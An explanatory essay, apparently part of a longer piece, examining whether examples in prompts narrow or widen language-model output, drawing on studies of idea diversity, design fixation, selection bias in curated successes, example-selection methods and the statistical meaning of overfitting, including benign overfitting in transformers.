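| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.585 |
| GPT-4, six examples | 0.572 |
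| o3-mini | 0.495 |

The gap in idea variety between GPT-4 Turbo and o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organisers, is almost 20 times the gap between GPT-4 with and without examples. The comparison is imperfect because the newer models' ideas were picked at random from 2,000 ideas written in 20 batches. Still, someone who switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo and also added six examples would probably have ended up with more varied ideas. The researchers didn't test examples on the newer models, so examples could have a larger or smaller effect on them.

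Whether lost diversity matters depends on what the ideas are for. Student ideas that were very different from any of GPT-4's tended to have lower purchase intent, so much of what the model missed would have sold poorly. Students and GPT-4 also had the same number of ideas above the overall median for both purchase intent and novelty. But a company looking for a new product needs one very good idea rather than a good average, and that idea might be one the model rarely proposes.

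Asking a model for more ideas recovers some of the missing range. The average distance from a student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea fell from 0.546 with 100 model ideas to 0.478 with 1,000. The most isolated student idea was still much further away, at 0.711, down from 0.762. If examples do make rare ideas rarer, generating a larger pool is a cheap but partial remedy.

### When more examples widen the output

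Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked models to write Wikipedia-style biographies and varied the number of examples in the prompt. Adding examples made the chat models' output more diverse, but diversity levelled off after a few examples. The chat models were the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, along with Vicuna, which is based on Llama 2.

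The measures come from research on image generation. The researchers took 4,000 real biographies as a reference set and had each model write 4,000 more. They computed an embedding for each text and drew a ball around it that reached as far as its fourth-nearest neighbour in the same set. Together, the balls around a set of texts form the region that the set covers. Let $S_{\text{ref}}$ be the region covered by the $N$ real biographies and $S_{\text{out}}$ the region covered by the $N$ generated ones. Then

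$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{number of generated texts in } S_{\text{ref}}}{N}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{number of real texts in } S_{\text{out}}}{N}$$

Precision measures quality, meaning how closely the output resembles good biographies. Recall measures diversity, meaning how much of the real range the model covers. Both rose as the chat models received more examples.

Initially, a chat version of Mistral with one example in the prompt wrote repeatedly about Albert Einstein and then Marie Curie. A base version of Llama 2 with 11 examples wrote biographies of a German philologist, a Scottish footballer, a Ukrainian footballer and an American rapper, but they contained many errors and stray fragments.

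This finding is compatible with the GPT-4 result, most obviously because the examples were different. Biographies of assorted people show a model that variety is wanted, as did the request itself. Six successful products introduced as inspiration show it what succeeds. In the earlier calculation with four kinds of list, three storage ideas narrowed the output, while a mixed set of three widened it.

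The baselines differed too. A model that keeps returning to Marie Curie has almost no diversity to lose, so nearly any change to the prompt could make its output more diverse. Without examples, GPT-4's ideas were less diverse than the students', but its 100 ideas were at least different products.

The two measures of diversity also respond differently when a model's output moves from one subject to another. If a reference set has four footballers, three musicians, two politicians and one scientist, a model that writes only about scientists covers 10% of it and a model that writes only about footballers covers 40%, although both are equally narrow. Examples from Wikipedia could raise recall by moving the output from scientists, who are uncommon in the reference set, to more common professions. This is probably not the whole explanation, because recall in the biography experiment also correlated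 with measures that use no reference set, including GPT-3.5's ratings of variety. But some of the reported gain in diversity could be moving in the sense of premise 2.

Le Bronnec and colleagues do not say whether the prompt for each of the 4,000 biographies had different examples. If it did, some of the variety came from changing the examples between runs. Terwiesch and colleagues used the same six examples throughout. A person who wants consistent output will usually keep the examples fixed too, and would then get less benefit from them than the biography results suggest.

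### One example in the prompts of newer models

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on 12 models, including several of the leading models of late 2025. The researchers used ten prompts asking for creative uses of a plastic bottle and ran each prompt 100 times on every model. One prompt included the example of using the bottle to store and dispense yarn without tangles. Software scored each idea's originality from 1 to 5.

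The table gives the results for four of the models and the average for all 12. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over the 100 runs, and so measure stability.

| Model | Originality, no example | Originality, one example | Ideas per response, no example | Ideas per response, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.50 (0.06) | 3.49 (0.06) | 44.9 (7.1) | 39.4 (9.7) |
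| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.03 (0.10) | 3.95 (0.12) | 13.3 (2.6) | 10.7 (1.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.50 (0.03) | 3.48 (0.04) | 176.6 (29.7) | 168.6 (33.2) |
| Grok 4.1 | 3.52 (0.09) | 3.56 (0.07) | 21.9 (3.2) | 24.9 (3.9) |
| All 12 models | 3.49 | 3.48 | 57.6 | 49.5 |

The example made almost no difference to originality, but it shortened the lists by 14% on average, and 11 of the 12 models gave fewer ideas. With a shorter list, a user can see fewer unusual ideas even if each idea is as original as before.

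The example also did not make the output more stable. Across the 12 models, the standard deviation of originality went down in three, up in four and stayed the same in five. For the number of ideas, it went down in five and up in seven. The lists got shorter without becoming more consistent on either measure, so the example did not bring the benefit for which people usually accept some loss of variety. Examples probably improve stability more when they show a format, but every prompt in this experiment already specified one.

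The prompt that added a ban on titles and colons to the plain request produced less diverse ideas than every other prompt, including the one with the example. More than 100 of its ideas were exact duplicates of common suggestions such as a miniature greenhouse. Haase and colleagues think this happened because the models had to abandon their usual formats and fell back on identical phrases. Examples could therefore narrow ideas partly through the format they impose.

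Other prompts had large effects on originality. Telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet raised the average from 3.49 to 3.89, and advising it to think across different fields raised the average to 3.88. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variation in originality, differences between models for 41%, and differences between runs of the same prompt on the same model for 11%. The scores were therefore sensitive enough to show the effect of a prompt, and giving one example had very little effect.

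A single example for a single object is a weak test of what six or twenty past successes would do, but premise 2 now looks too general. Examples slightly narrowed the range of GPT-4's ideas and widened the range of biographies written by older chat models. In newer models, ideas were about as original with one example as without it. Whether a set of examples narrows the output seems to depend on how varied the examples are, how narrow the output was without them, and what the prompt asks the model to do with them.

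### Design fixation as a rival to overfitting

Research on human creativity offers an alternative to the overfitting analogy. Design fixation is the tendency of people who have seen an example to reuse its features in their own designs, even when told not to. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) reviews this research. In some experiments, product developers who had seen existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas. In a 2008 experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, participants borrowed from examples without realising it, although they had been told not to. In a 2013 analysis of a crowdsourcing site, Barry Bayus found that people who had proposed a successful idea proposed less diverse ideas afterwards because they stuck to its features.

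Psychologists have two main explanations for this. Bringing some items to mind can make related items harder to recall, and people can mistake something they saw earlier for their own idea. But examples don't always have this effect. Terwiesch and colleagues cite studies in which people had more novel ideas after seeing a diverse set of other people's ideas, which resembles the result for biographies.

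Overfitting makes a model's predictions worse on new data, whereas fixation narrows the range of ideas a designer considers without necessarily making each idea worse. The GPT-4 experiment looks more like mild fixation, since diversity fell a little while purchase intent, if anything, rose. But the experiment couldn't have revealed overfitting. College-age consumers rated the new ideas, and the six examples were written for that same market, so the experiment didn't test whether the examples would carry over to different customers.

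If models fixate as people do, an instruction to avoid the examples should have little effect. Deng and colleagues tested a similar instruction, to make ideas different from one another. They asked 99 people, and GPT-4o in 99 separate sessions, for ten fitness products each, one at a time, with the earlier ideas visible. They labelled each idea with one of nine areas of fitness, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms (28 categories in all), and counted how quickly new categories appeared over the ten ideas. They used this as their main measure instead of embeddings to avoid being misled by wording.

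People and GPT-4o both added 1.02 new categories per idea, out of a possible 3, because each idea has three labels. Deng and colleagues conclude that both were fixated on their earlier ideas. They then had both write ten short ideas, revise them to differ more from one another, and then write the final versions. GPT-4o's rate rose to 1.35, while people's stayed about the same, at 1.04. GPT-4o wrote all ten ideas at once in this version, but its rate also rose when the researchers kept the original one-at-a-time format. So if this is fixation, instructions can reduce it more easily in a model than in a person.

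Fixation may not be why the model adds new categories slowly. A model with a narrow range of ideas would do the same even if it ignored what it had already written. To test whether earlier ideas hold the model back, one can compare ten ideas from one session with the first ideas from ten separate sessions, where there were no earlier ideas. GPT-4o's first ideas from ten sessions covered 8.7 categories on average, while a rate of 1.02 categories per idea implies roughly 12 after ten ideas in one session. The model therefore covered more categories when it could see its earlier ideas.

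Terwiesch and colleagues found the same pattern with product ideas for students. GPT-4o's diversity was 0.679 when it wrote many ideas in one session and 0.452 when each idea came from a new session. In both experiments, the prompt listed ideas the model had already given, and a request for another idea implies a different one. This helps explain why the model's own ideas could widen its output when a list of recommended ideas might narrow it.

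The experiment by Deng and colleagues did keep one kind of supplied text in the prompt throughout, a description of a person whose perspective the model should take. Some sessions used a randomly chosen ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Each of these sessions became narrower, with the rate falling from 1.02 to 0.88, but the sessions differed much more from one another because each had a different person. Together, the 99 sessions produced 208 combinations of the three labels, up from 89 without the descriptions and equal to the number that people produced. With the added instruction to revise the ideas, 83 sessions produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 from 83 people.

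Examples of past work might have the same effect. A fixed set would keep every session near the same starting point, whereas a different set for each session might narrow each response and still widen the overall pool of ideas. The experiment didn't test this, because it used descriptions of people rather than examples of products, but it would be easy to try.

Carichon and colleagues also report fixation in models' default behaviour. They wrote 81 design tasks covering products, services, strategies and procedures, and gave them to five models with 25 prompts. Each prompt combined a task with a method for generating ideas and instructions for the output. The researchers varied the method and the wording of the task, but did not compare prompts with and without example solutions.

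Every prompt based on a creativity method did better than the plain prompts. Short instructions to go beyond obvious answers or leave the usual categories were among the most effective for novelty, and often did better than elaborate methods developed for human designers. But the models' ideas still resembled one another and leaned strongly towards digital technology. Carichon and colleagues call this fixation because the models keep returning to familiar solutions. These solutions come from training, so removing examples from the prompt would not prevent them.

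These default habits matter because examples can do little to narrow an output that is already narrow. Newer models may start from an even smaller range than GPT-4o did. When Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the first ideas from ten sessions covered only 4.2 categories on average, close to the minimum of three, which means the ideas were for almost the same product.

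The instructions that accompany the examples may matter as much as the examples. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write slogans, short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects. In some conditions, the model saw one or more earlier responses and had to produce something different. This could make the set of responses considerably more diverse, but it took a lot of computation because the earlier responses had to be generated first. The models reached a similar level of diversity with less computation when they planned five broad directions and then wrote separately in each.

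The earlier responses were the models' own, and nobody had selected them for success, but the same method could be applied to past winners. A prompt could present the laundry basket, the bunk-bed shelf and the desk lamp as existing products and ask for something that solves a different problem. This would defeat part of the purpose of giving examples, since the model would no longer be trying to imitate the winners. If the six examples improved GPT-4's ideas by showing it what students like, such a prompt might reduce that improvement as well as the narrowing.

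## What curated examples of past work leave out

Premise 3 is that examples from past work carry patterns that need not hold in the new case. We can predict some of the patterns that will fail from how people collect examples. An example usually reaches a prompt only if it succeeded, was published or became well known, and came from a group and period that somebody chose to study.

### Examples that succeeded

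A set of winners shows what successful work was like, which is easy to mistake for what makes work succeed. Suppose that a contest receives 80 pitches for storage products and 20 for food products, and that 10% of the storage pitches and 20% of the food pitches win. The result is eight storage winners and four food winners:

$$P(\text{storage} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{P(\text{win} \mid \text{storage})\,P(\text{storage})}{P(\text{win})} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.12} = 67\%$$

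Two-thirds of the winners are storage products, although a food pitch was twice as likely to win as a storage pitch. Including the 88 losing pitches would make this visible, but people seldom put losers in a prompt. The six ideas in GPT-4's prompt have the same weakness because they are all winners. Examples like these would mislead a model when the most common kind of winner has worse odds than other kinds. They would also mislead it when the new case resembles the losing pitches, because nothing in the prompt shows what to avoid.

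*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robotics agent that drew lessons from seven successful training attempts at placing a pen in a holder. In four of them, the success signal came during a late adjustment, when the pen already seemed to be standing in the holder. In its notes, the agent recommended such adjustments but added that they might not explain the success. With these notes, it succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests. At most 5% of the movements in any failed test matched stored ones, so the agent wasn't replaying old movements. These results don't prove that the lesson caused the failures, because pen placement may simply be hard. But the agent couldn't tell from successes alone whether the late adjustment mattered. It would also have needed attempts that included the adjustment and failed.

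### Examples that were published

Ego depletion is the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it for the next task. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) imagines an AI system that has to propose ways of improving self-control. Many older experiments support ego depletion, but a large multi-laboratory replication in 2016 found little evidence for it. If the system retrieves only the older papers, it will probably propose interventions based on an effect that may not exist. Those papers could be misleading as a set even if each one honestly reported a real experiment. The same problem would arise in any new case where the true effect is small or absent.

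Selection for publication can strongly favour positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of standard psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the result. The main result was positive in 96% of 152 standard papers but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Ten examples drawn at random from the standard papers would include nine or ten positive results on average, compared with four or five from the Registered Reports. Some of the gap may exist because researchers choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt.

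Lee also proposes a direct test of the harm, but has not run it. A model would estimate a clinical trial's chance of success from what was known when the trial began, with records of related trials in its prompt. The records would cover successful trials, failed trials or both. Lee expects that showing the model only successful trials would make its estimates worse than showing it no records.

The evidence about what models propose by default is stronger. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 models research puzzles from preprints and asked for hypotheses. Every model was less likely than the preprints' researchers to predict that an expected effect would be absent, although the researchers did so in only 0.8% of papers. In 90.6% of the cases where the researchers had made such a prediction, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues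 suggest that the cause may be the scarcity of negative findings in training data, but they cannot establish this, partly because the researchers also had preliminary results and experience to draw on.

They also found that giving the models more of the published literature, either through a paper's introduction and review of related work or through web search, did not close the gap. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced hypotheses that were about as diverse overall as the authors' own. A set of responses to a prompt can therefore score well on diversity and still lack a whole category.

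*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that language models tend to overestimate real behavioural effects when they simulate experiments. A literature of mostly positive results would make this more likely, though other causes are possible.

### Examples from other people and other times

The invented dormitory products came from students who lived on campus, but the new customers commute. Examples can also go out of date. 2019 survey answers about commuting would be a poor basis for simulating today's office workers, many of whom now work partly from home.

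Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, measured the effect of one such mismatch. Models had to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with four similar reviews as examples. When the examples came from shopping reviews instead of film reviews, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 93.9% to 89.5%, and that of Gemma 2 9B from 93.8% to 89.4%. This is probably because some words change their meaning between the two kinds of review. For example, "predictable" is praise for a kettle but not for a thriller. Examples from the wrong population were still better than none, as Llama scored only 87.5% and Gemma 67.5% without any examples.

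Experience from elsewhere can also make an agent perform worse than it would with none. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, tested agents on ordinary questions and unanswerable ones, such as those with a false premise. The agents could consult a memory of guidance from 200 earlier questions. The researchers built this memory in four ways and scored the agents out of 100, counting both correct answers and sensible refusals.

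DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell with all four methods, from 64.6 without memory to between 61.8 and 64.3, when the memory came from questions written by crowdworkers and the test questions came from a database of facts. When the sources were swapped, three of the methods raised its score by 2 to 3 points. Past experience from a different setting is therefore not always harmful, but the user may not be able to tell in advance whether it will be.

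### AI-written papers on crowded and sparse topics

One would expect a model that learned from past work to do better where that work is dense than where it is thin. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), a working paper from the Geneva Graduate Institute, tests this on whole research papers from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich. In that project, AI agents find public data, analyse it and write economic policy studies. The papers compete in a tournament with human-written papers from leading economics journals. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares two papers at a time and picks the better one.

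Zampa measured how well the existing literature supports each paper's topic. This involved computing embeddings for the tournament papers' abstracts and for about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000. The literature support of paper $i$ depends on its similarity $s_{ij}$ to its 100 nearest neighbours, the set $N(i)$:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e^{(s_{ij}-1)/\tau}$$

The parameter $\tau$ controls how quickly a neighbour's contribution shrinks with distance. At the main setting of 0.1, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.37 and one with a similarity of 0.7 contributes 0.05. Papers on crowded topics therefore score higher than unusual papers.

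Zampa then estimated how tournament results change with literature support, adjusting for the number of matches and the share of AI-written opponents. The first measure of results was the Elo rating used in chess, where the gap between two ratings implies a probability of winning. The second was a cautious skill score, equal to a paper's estimated skill minus three times the uncertainty in that estimate. The table gives the change in each measure for a rise of one standard deviation in literature support, with 95% confidence intervals.

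| | AI-written papers (928) | Human-written papers (41) |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | +45.0 (6.9 to 83.1) | +10.8 (−34.3 to 56.0) |
| Cautious skill score | +1.20 (0.15 to 2.26) | +0.27 (−0.74 to 1.28) |

AI-written papers did better on crowded topics, by an estimated 45 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, that gives a paper a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent. The effect is modest compared with the 480-point gap between human-written papers, which averaged 1743, and AI-written ones, which averaged 1263. Across the six values of $\tau$ that Zampa tried, the estimate for AI-written papers ranged from about 33 to 95 points.

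Whether human-written papers differ in this respect is much less certain. Their confidence interval for Elo includes the 45 points found for AI-written papers. A direct comparison of the two groups found a significant difference in the cautious skill score but not in Elo.

Zampa uses the comparison to answer a rival explanation, that the AI judge favours familiar work. If it did, human-written papers on familiar topics should have benefited too. But 41 papers are too few to rule out such a bias, and they are themselves a curated set of successes. A paper on an obscure topic may have to be exceptionally good to get into a leading journal. If so, the obscure papers in the human sample would be unusually strong, which would hide any advantage the judge gives to familiar topics. Zampa suggests adding unpublished and rejected human papers and using human judges.

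The judge is instructed to reward novel questions, which counts somewhat against the rival explanation. However, Bao and colleagues found that AI judges are poor at assessing novelty. On a scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-written hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. Human experts' ratings did not support this preference. This is a reason not to treat AI judges' verdicts as a neutral measure of quality, though it doesn't show that they prefer familiar topics. Crowded topics may also have better public data, which would help any agent, whatever its training.

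Even if Zampa's explanation is right, it concerns what a model learned in training, which literature support measures only roughly. The study did not vary the examples in the agents' prompts. An agent could be weak on an obscure topic because of its training and still improve when its prompt includes a few good papers on it. The study is therefore only indirect evidence for premise 3.

### Restoring the failures

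A defender of few-shot prompting could reply that all these problems come from how people select examples rather than from using examples. If so, better selection should remove much of the harm.

One remedy is to include failures. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 as an agent that had to search for suitable software tools and use them to answer requests. After each batch of 20 tasks, a model wrote general lessons from successful steps, failed steps, or both, depending on the condition. The agent received these lessons in later tasks. Each condition covered 720 tasks.

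| Lessons in the prompt | Required tools found | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures led the agent to more of the tools it needed, and lessons from successes made it faster. Combining them gave nearly the full benefit of each, although the three sets of lessons did not differ significantly in how often the agent answered correctly. Lessons from successes alone still led the agent to more of the required tools than no lessons did, so they did not narrow its search. These lessons may have been less one-sided than examples taken only from successful tasks, because a successful step could come from a task that failed overall.

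*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) also found that agents did better with insights from failed runs than from successful ones, and best with both. But these studies used written lessons, and the result may not apply to examples that show the past work itself. Tan and colleagues found that failures were useful as a source of general principles, while descriptive records of past runs worked better when the runs had succeeded. Someone who pastes in complete past cases may therefore gain less from adding failures than someone who summarises their lessons.

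### Choosing varied examples

Another remedy is to choose examples that differ from one another. Software often picks the stored examples most similar to the new case, and these tend to be similar to each other. *Legal2LogicICL* (2026), on translating legal cases into logical formulas, warns that such a set can make a model rely on narrow patterns involving particular entities.

Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, used a method called maximal marginal relevance. It picks examples one at a time, each time choosing the candidate $u$ with the highest score

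$$\alpha\,\text{sim}(x,u) - (1-\alpha)\max_{s \in S}\,\text{sim}(u,s)$$

Here $x$ is the new case, $S$ is the set of examples already chosen, and sim measures similarity. The first term rewards similarity to the new case, and the second penalises similarity to the closest example in $S$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the set already contains a folding laundry basket. Another folding basket has a similarity of 0.8 to the new request and 0.9 to the first basket. A lunch box has a similarity of 0.6 to the request and 0.2 to the first basket. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, the second basket scores 0.29 and the lunch box 0.36, so the method picks the lunch box. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the scores are 0.63 and 0.52, so it picks the second basket.

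Kapuriya and colleagues tested the method with Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on judging sentiment, grammar and whether one sentence follows from another, and on sorting questions by type. Across 24 combinations of task, model and similarity measure, the method beat plain similarity in 15, tied in 2 and lost in 7. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.2% to a gain of 9.7%, but the largest gain came from comparing ten varied examples with a single similar one, because the researchers tuned the number of examples separately for each method. The test cases also came from the same datasets as the examples, so the results do not show what happens when a new case is different from the examples.

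Xiao and colleagues did test that, with models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Their balanced method resembles maximal marginal relevance, but penalises a candidate's average similarity to the examples already chosen instead of its highest similarity to any one of them. The table shows accuracy with four examples, drawn first from the same dataset as the new cases and then from a different one.

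| New cases | Source of the examples | Llama 3.1 8B, similar | Llama 3.1 8B, balanced | Gemma 2 9B, similar | Gemma 2 9B, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Film reviews | 93.9% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| Film reviews | Shopping reviews | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| Common-sense questions | Common-sense questions | 72.4% | 72.8% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| Common-sense questions | School science questions | 66.7% | 67.7% | 68.9% | 69.5% |

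Xiao and colleagues conclude that diversity helps with unfamiliar queries, but the gains are at most one percentage point. With film reviews, similar examples lost their advantage and balanced ones had almost none. Changing the source of the examples lowered performance by several points regardless of how they were chosen, so choosing varied examples recovered little of the loss.

A harder test used school-level maths problems as examples for more advanced ones. An additional method in this test first built a varied core of 100 examples, then picked the most similar ones from it. It averaged 48.2% over four models and two prompt lengths, while the balanced method and choosing by similarity alone both averaged 47.3%. (The averages printed in the paper are higher because they divide the sum of eight results by six.) The balanced method showed its clearest gains on GeoQuery, which involves translating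 geography questions into database queries. It did better there than choosing by similarity alone even when the new questions were like the stored ones, and its relative advantage grew when they were not.

Similar examples still did better in several settings. For all three main models, they were the best choice for film reviews when the examples were also film reviews. On the advanced maths problems, they averaged 48.7% when the examples came from the same collection, compared with 46.7% for the varied core. Too much diversity can also lower scores. On GeoQuery, Llama 3.1 8B with four examples scored 71.1% with the balanced method, 62.8% with similar examples, 33.8% with the varied core and 12.5% with random examples.

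The reply is therefore partly right, since the choice of examples affects the result. But these methods can choose only from the examples that somebody kept. A varied set of winning products contains no losing ones, and a varied set of ego depletion papers from before 2016 does not contain the failed replication. *UCS* (2026) makes the related point that methods based on similarity or diversity do not measure how much of a task the chosen examples cover.

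Accuracy on unfamiliar queries also doesn't measure how open a model is to responses that nobody anticipated. In the film-review test, Xiao and colleagues compared the probabilities of just two words, "great" and "terrible", and counted the likelier one as the model's answer. The maths problems had known solutions. Better examples could help a model reach an expected answer in a new setting without making an unexpected one any more likely.

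## What overfitting means and how far the term fits a prompt

Google Cloud warns that too many examples can make a model "overfit", a term from statistics that only partly applies to prompts. The difference matters in practice because the standard remedy for overfitting is more data, whereas adding examples to a prompt sometimes makes the answers worse.

### Overfitting in a curve

Suppose the true relationship between two quantities is $y = x$. Someone measures it at three points, with random error, and gets (0, 0), (1, 1.3) and (2, 1.8). The quadratic curve $y = 1.7x - 0.4x^2$ passes through all three points. The least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest total squared error, is about $y = 0.13 + 0.9x$ and narrowly misses each of them. But at $x = 4$, where the true value is 4, the line predicts about 3.7 and the quadratic predicts 0.4.

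Training error is a model's average error on the data used to fit it. With squared errors, for $n$ points and a fitted curve $\hat f$, it is

$$E_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \hat f(x_i)\right)^2$$

Test error is the same average over new data, and a large gap between training and test error is the usual sign of overfitting. The quadratic has a training error of zero and a squared error of 12.96 at $x = 4$. The line has a training error of 0.04 and a squared error of 0.07 at the same point.

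The quadratic does badly because it treats the measurement errors as part of the pattern. If someone measured the same three points again, the errors would be different and the curve would bend differently. Now imagine repeating the measurements many times and fitting a new curve each time. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much the predictions differ from one another. Together they determine the expected squared error at a point $x$, where $f(x)$ is the true value:

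$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f(x) - f(x))^2\right] = \underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\right)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\left(\hat f(x)\right)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The table compares the two curves with a cruder method that always predicts the average of the measured $y$ values. The last two columns use an assumed standard deviation of 0.3 for the measurement errors.

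| Method | Training error | Prediction at $x = 4$ | Bias squared at $x = 4$ | Variance at $x = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.58 | 1.03 | 9.00 | 0.03 |
| Line | 0.04 | 3.73 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 9.81 |

The constant is about as inaccurate as the quadratic, but for the opposite reason. It hardly changes from one set of measurements to the next (low variance), but it is too rigid to follow the true line (high bias). A more flexible method usually has less bias and more variance, which is called the bias-variance trade-off.

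More data reduces the variance. Averaging ten measurements at each point would cut the quadratic's variance at $x = 4$ from 9.81 to 0.98. Another remedy is regularisation, which penalises complicated fits. For example, one can minimise the total squared error plus six times the square of the $x^2$ coefficient. This shrinks the coefficient from −0.4 to −0.04 and raises the prediction at $x = 4$ from 0.4 to 3.4.

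This example is harsher than an ordinary test because $x = 4$ lies well outside the range of the measurements. At $x = 1.5$, the quadratic predicts 1.65 and the line 1.48, so the quadratic is still worse, but only slightly wrong. Most of its error at $x = 4$ comes from applying a flexible curve to a new kind of case. As with the dictator game, a test on data from the original setting would not reveal that error.

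### Matching the parts to a prompt

| Curve fitting | Closest equivalent in a prompt |
|---|---|
| Training data: the three points | The examples in the prompt, not the text on which the developer trained the model |
| Fitted parameters: the coefficients | The model's internal activity after processing the examples |
| Capacity: the range of curves that the method can fit | The range of patterns that the model can pick up from examples |
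| Regularisation: the penalty on curvature | What the model learned in training, and any instructions in the prompt |
| Test data: new points | The new cases that the user gives the model |

The best support for this comparison comes from small transformers trained only on numerical problems. Frei and Vardi (2024) review this research in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*. In one early experiment, researchers trained a network with GPT-2's architecture on many random linear regression problems. Given pairs of inputs and outputs from a new problem, it made predictions much like those of least squares, the method that produced the line above. Its weights did not change, so it must have computed the predictor while processing the examples.

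In a simplified transformer with a single layer, one can write the predictor down. Let $x_1, \dots, x_M$ be the examples, each a list of numbers, with labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1. The network's score for a new case is

$$\hat y = m^\top W\, x_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{where } m = \frac{y_1 x_1 + \dots + y_M x_M}{M}$$

and it assigns the new case to class +1 if the score is positive. The matrix $W$ comes from training and stays fixed. The average $m$ comes entirely from the examples and acts as the fitted parameters. For this network, then, the comparison with curve fitting is close to literal.

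### Benign overfitting in context

Frei and Vardi used this simplified network to show that memorising mislabelled examples need not harm predictions. In each of their classification tasks, examples of class +1 scatter around a point $\mu$ and those of class −1 around $-\mu$. An example of class $y_i$ is $x_i = y_i\mu + z_i$, where $z_i$ is random noise. The network trains on many such tasks with correct labels. It then gets $M$ examples from a new task, in which each label is wrong with probability $p < 1/2$.

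According to the theorem, the trained network does two things with high probability. If one of the $M$ examples appears again as the new case, the network repeats the label from the prompt, even if that label is wrong. On other cases, its error rate is barely above $p$, which is close to the best possible because the labels used to mark its answers are also wrong with probability $p$. Statisticians call this combination benign overfitting.

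To see how both can happen, replace $W$ with the identity matrix, a simplification that Frei and Vardi use to explain their proof. Dropping the factor $1/M$, the score of example $k$ in favour of its own label is

$$y_k x_k^\top \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i = |x_k|^2 + \sum_{i \neq k} y_k y_i\, x_k^\top x_i$$

The example's own contribution, $|x_k|^2$, always pushes the prediction towards the label in the prompt. If that label is wrong, the other examples mostly push the prediction away from it, but in high dimensions the example's own term can be larger than their combined contribution. A new case has no such term, so the correctly labelled majority of examples determines its prediction.

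Here are some made-up numbers. Take 20 examples with 10,000 dimensions each, and suppose that 4 of the labels are wrong. The result depends on how far $\mu$ is from the origin, which determines how well separated the classes are:

| Length of $\mu$ | Mislabelled example: own term | Mislabelled example: other examples | New case: score for the correct class | New case: typical noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
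| 3 | 10,009 | −117 | 108 | 449 | Memorises errors, about 60% right on new cases |
| 15 | 10,225 | −2,925 | 2,700 | 487 | Memorises errors, almost always right on new cases |
| 120 | 24,400 | −187,200 | 172,800 | 1,600 | Ignores errors, almost always right on new cases |

Only the middle row shows benign overfitting. In the simplest version of the theorem, the length of $\mu$ must grow faster than the fourth root of the number of dimensions but more slowly than the square root, and there must be many more dimensions than examples. Training requires well-separated classes and enough different tasks. The proof of this version assumes about as many tasks as dimensions.

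Frei and Vardi illustrate the idea with a list of countries and capitals that contains some mistakes. A model that overfitted benignly would repeat the mistakes for those countries and give the right capital for the rest. The list is only an illustration, because the theorem covers one simplified layer and data with a very regular shape. The theorem's new cases also come from the same task as the examples, so it does not apply to old examples in a new setting, which is the situation that matters for the argument against past examples.

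Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) trained this kind of classifier under a range of conditions in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*. One test used 1,500 dimensions and 20 examples, with 20% of the labels wrong in both the examples and the new cases. When the classes were well separated ($\mu$ of length 8.97), the classifier reproduced 99% of its example labels and matched 80% of the labels on new cases, the highest rate possible. When they were closer together ($\mu$ of length 1.35), it reproduced 75% of its example labels and matched about 50% of the new ones, which is no better than guessing.

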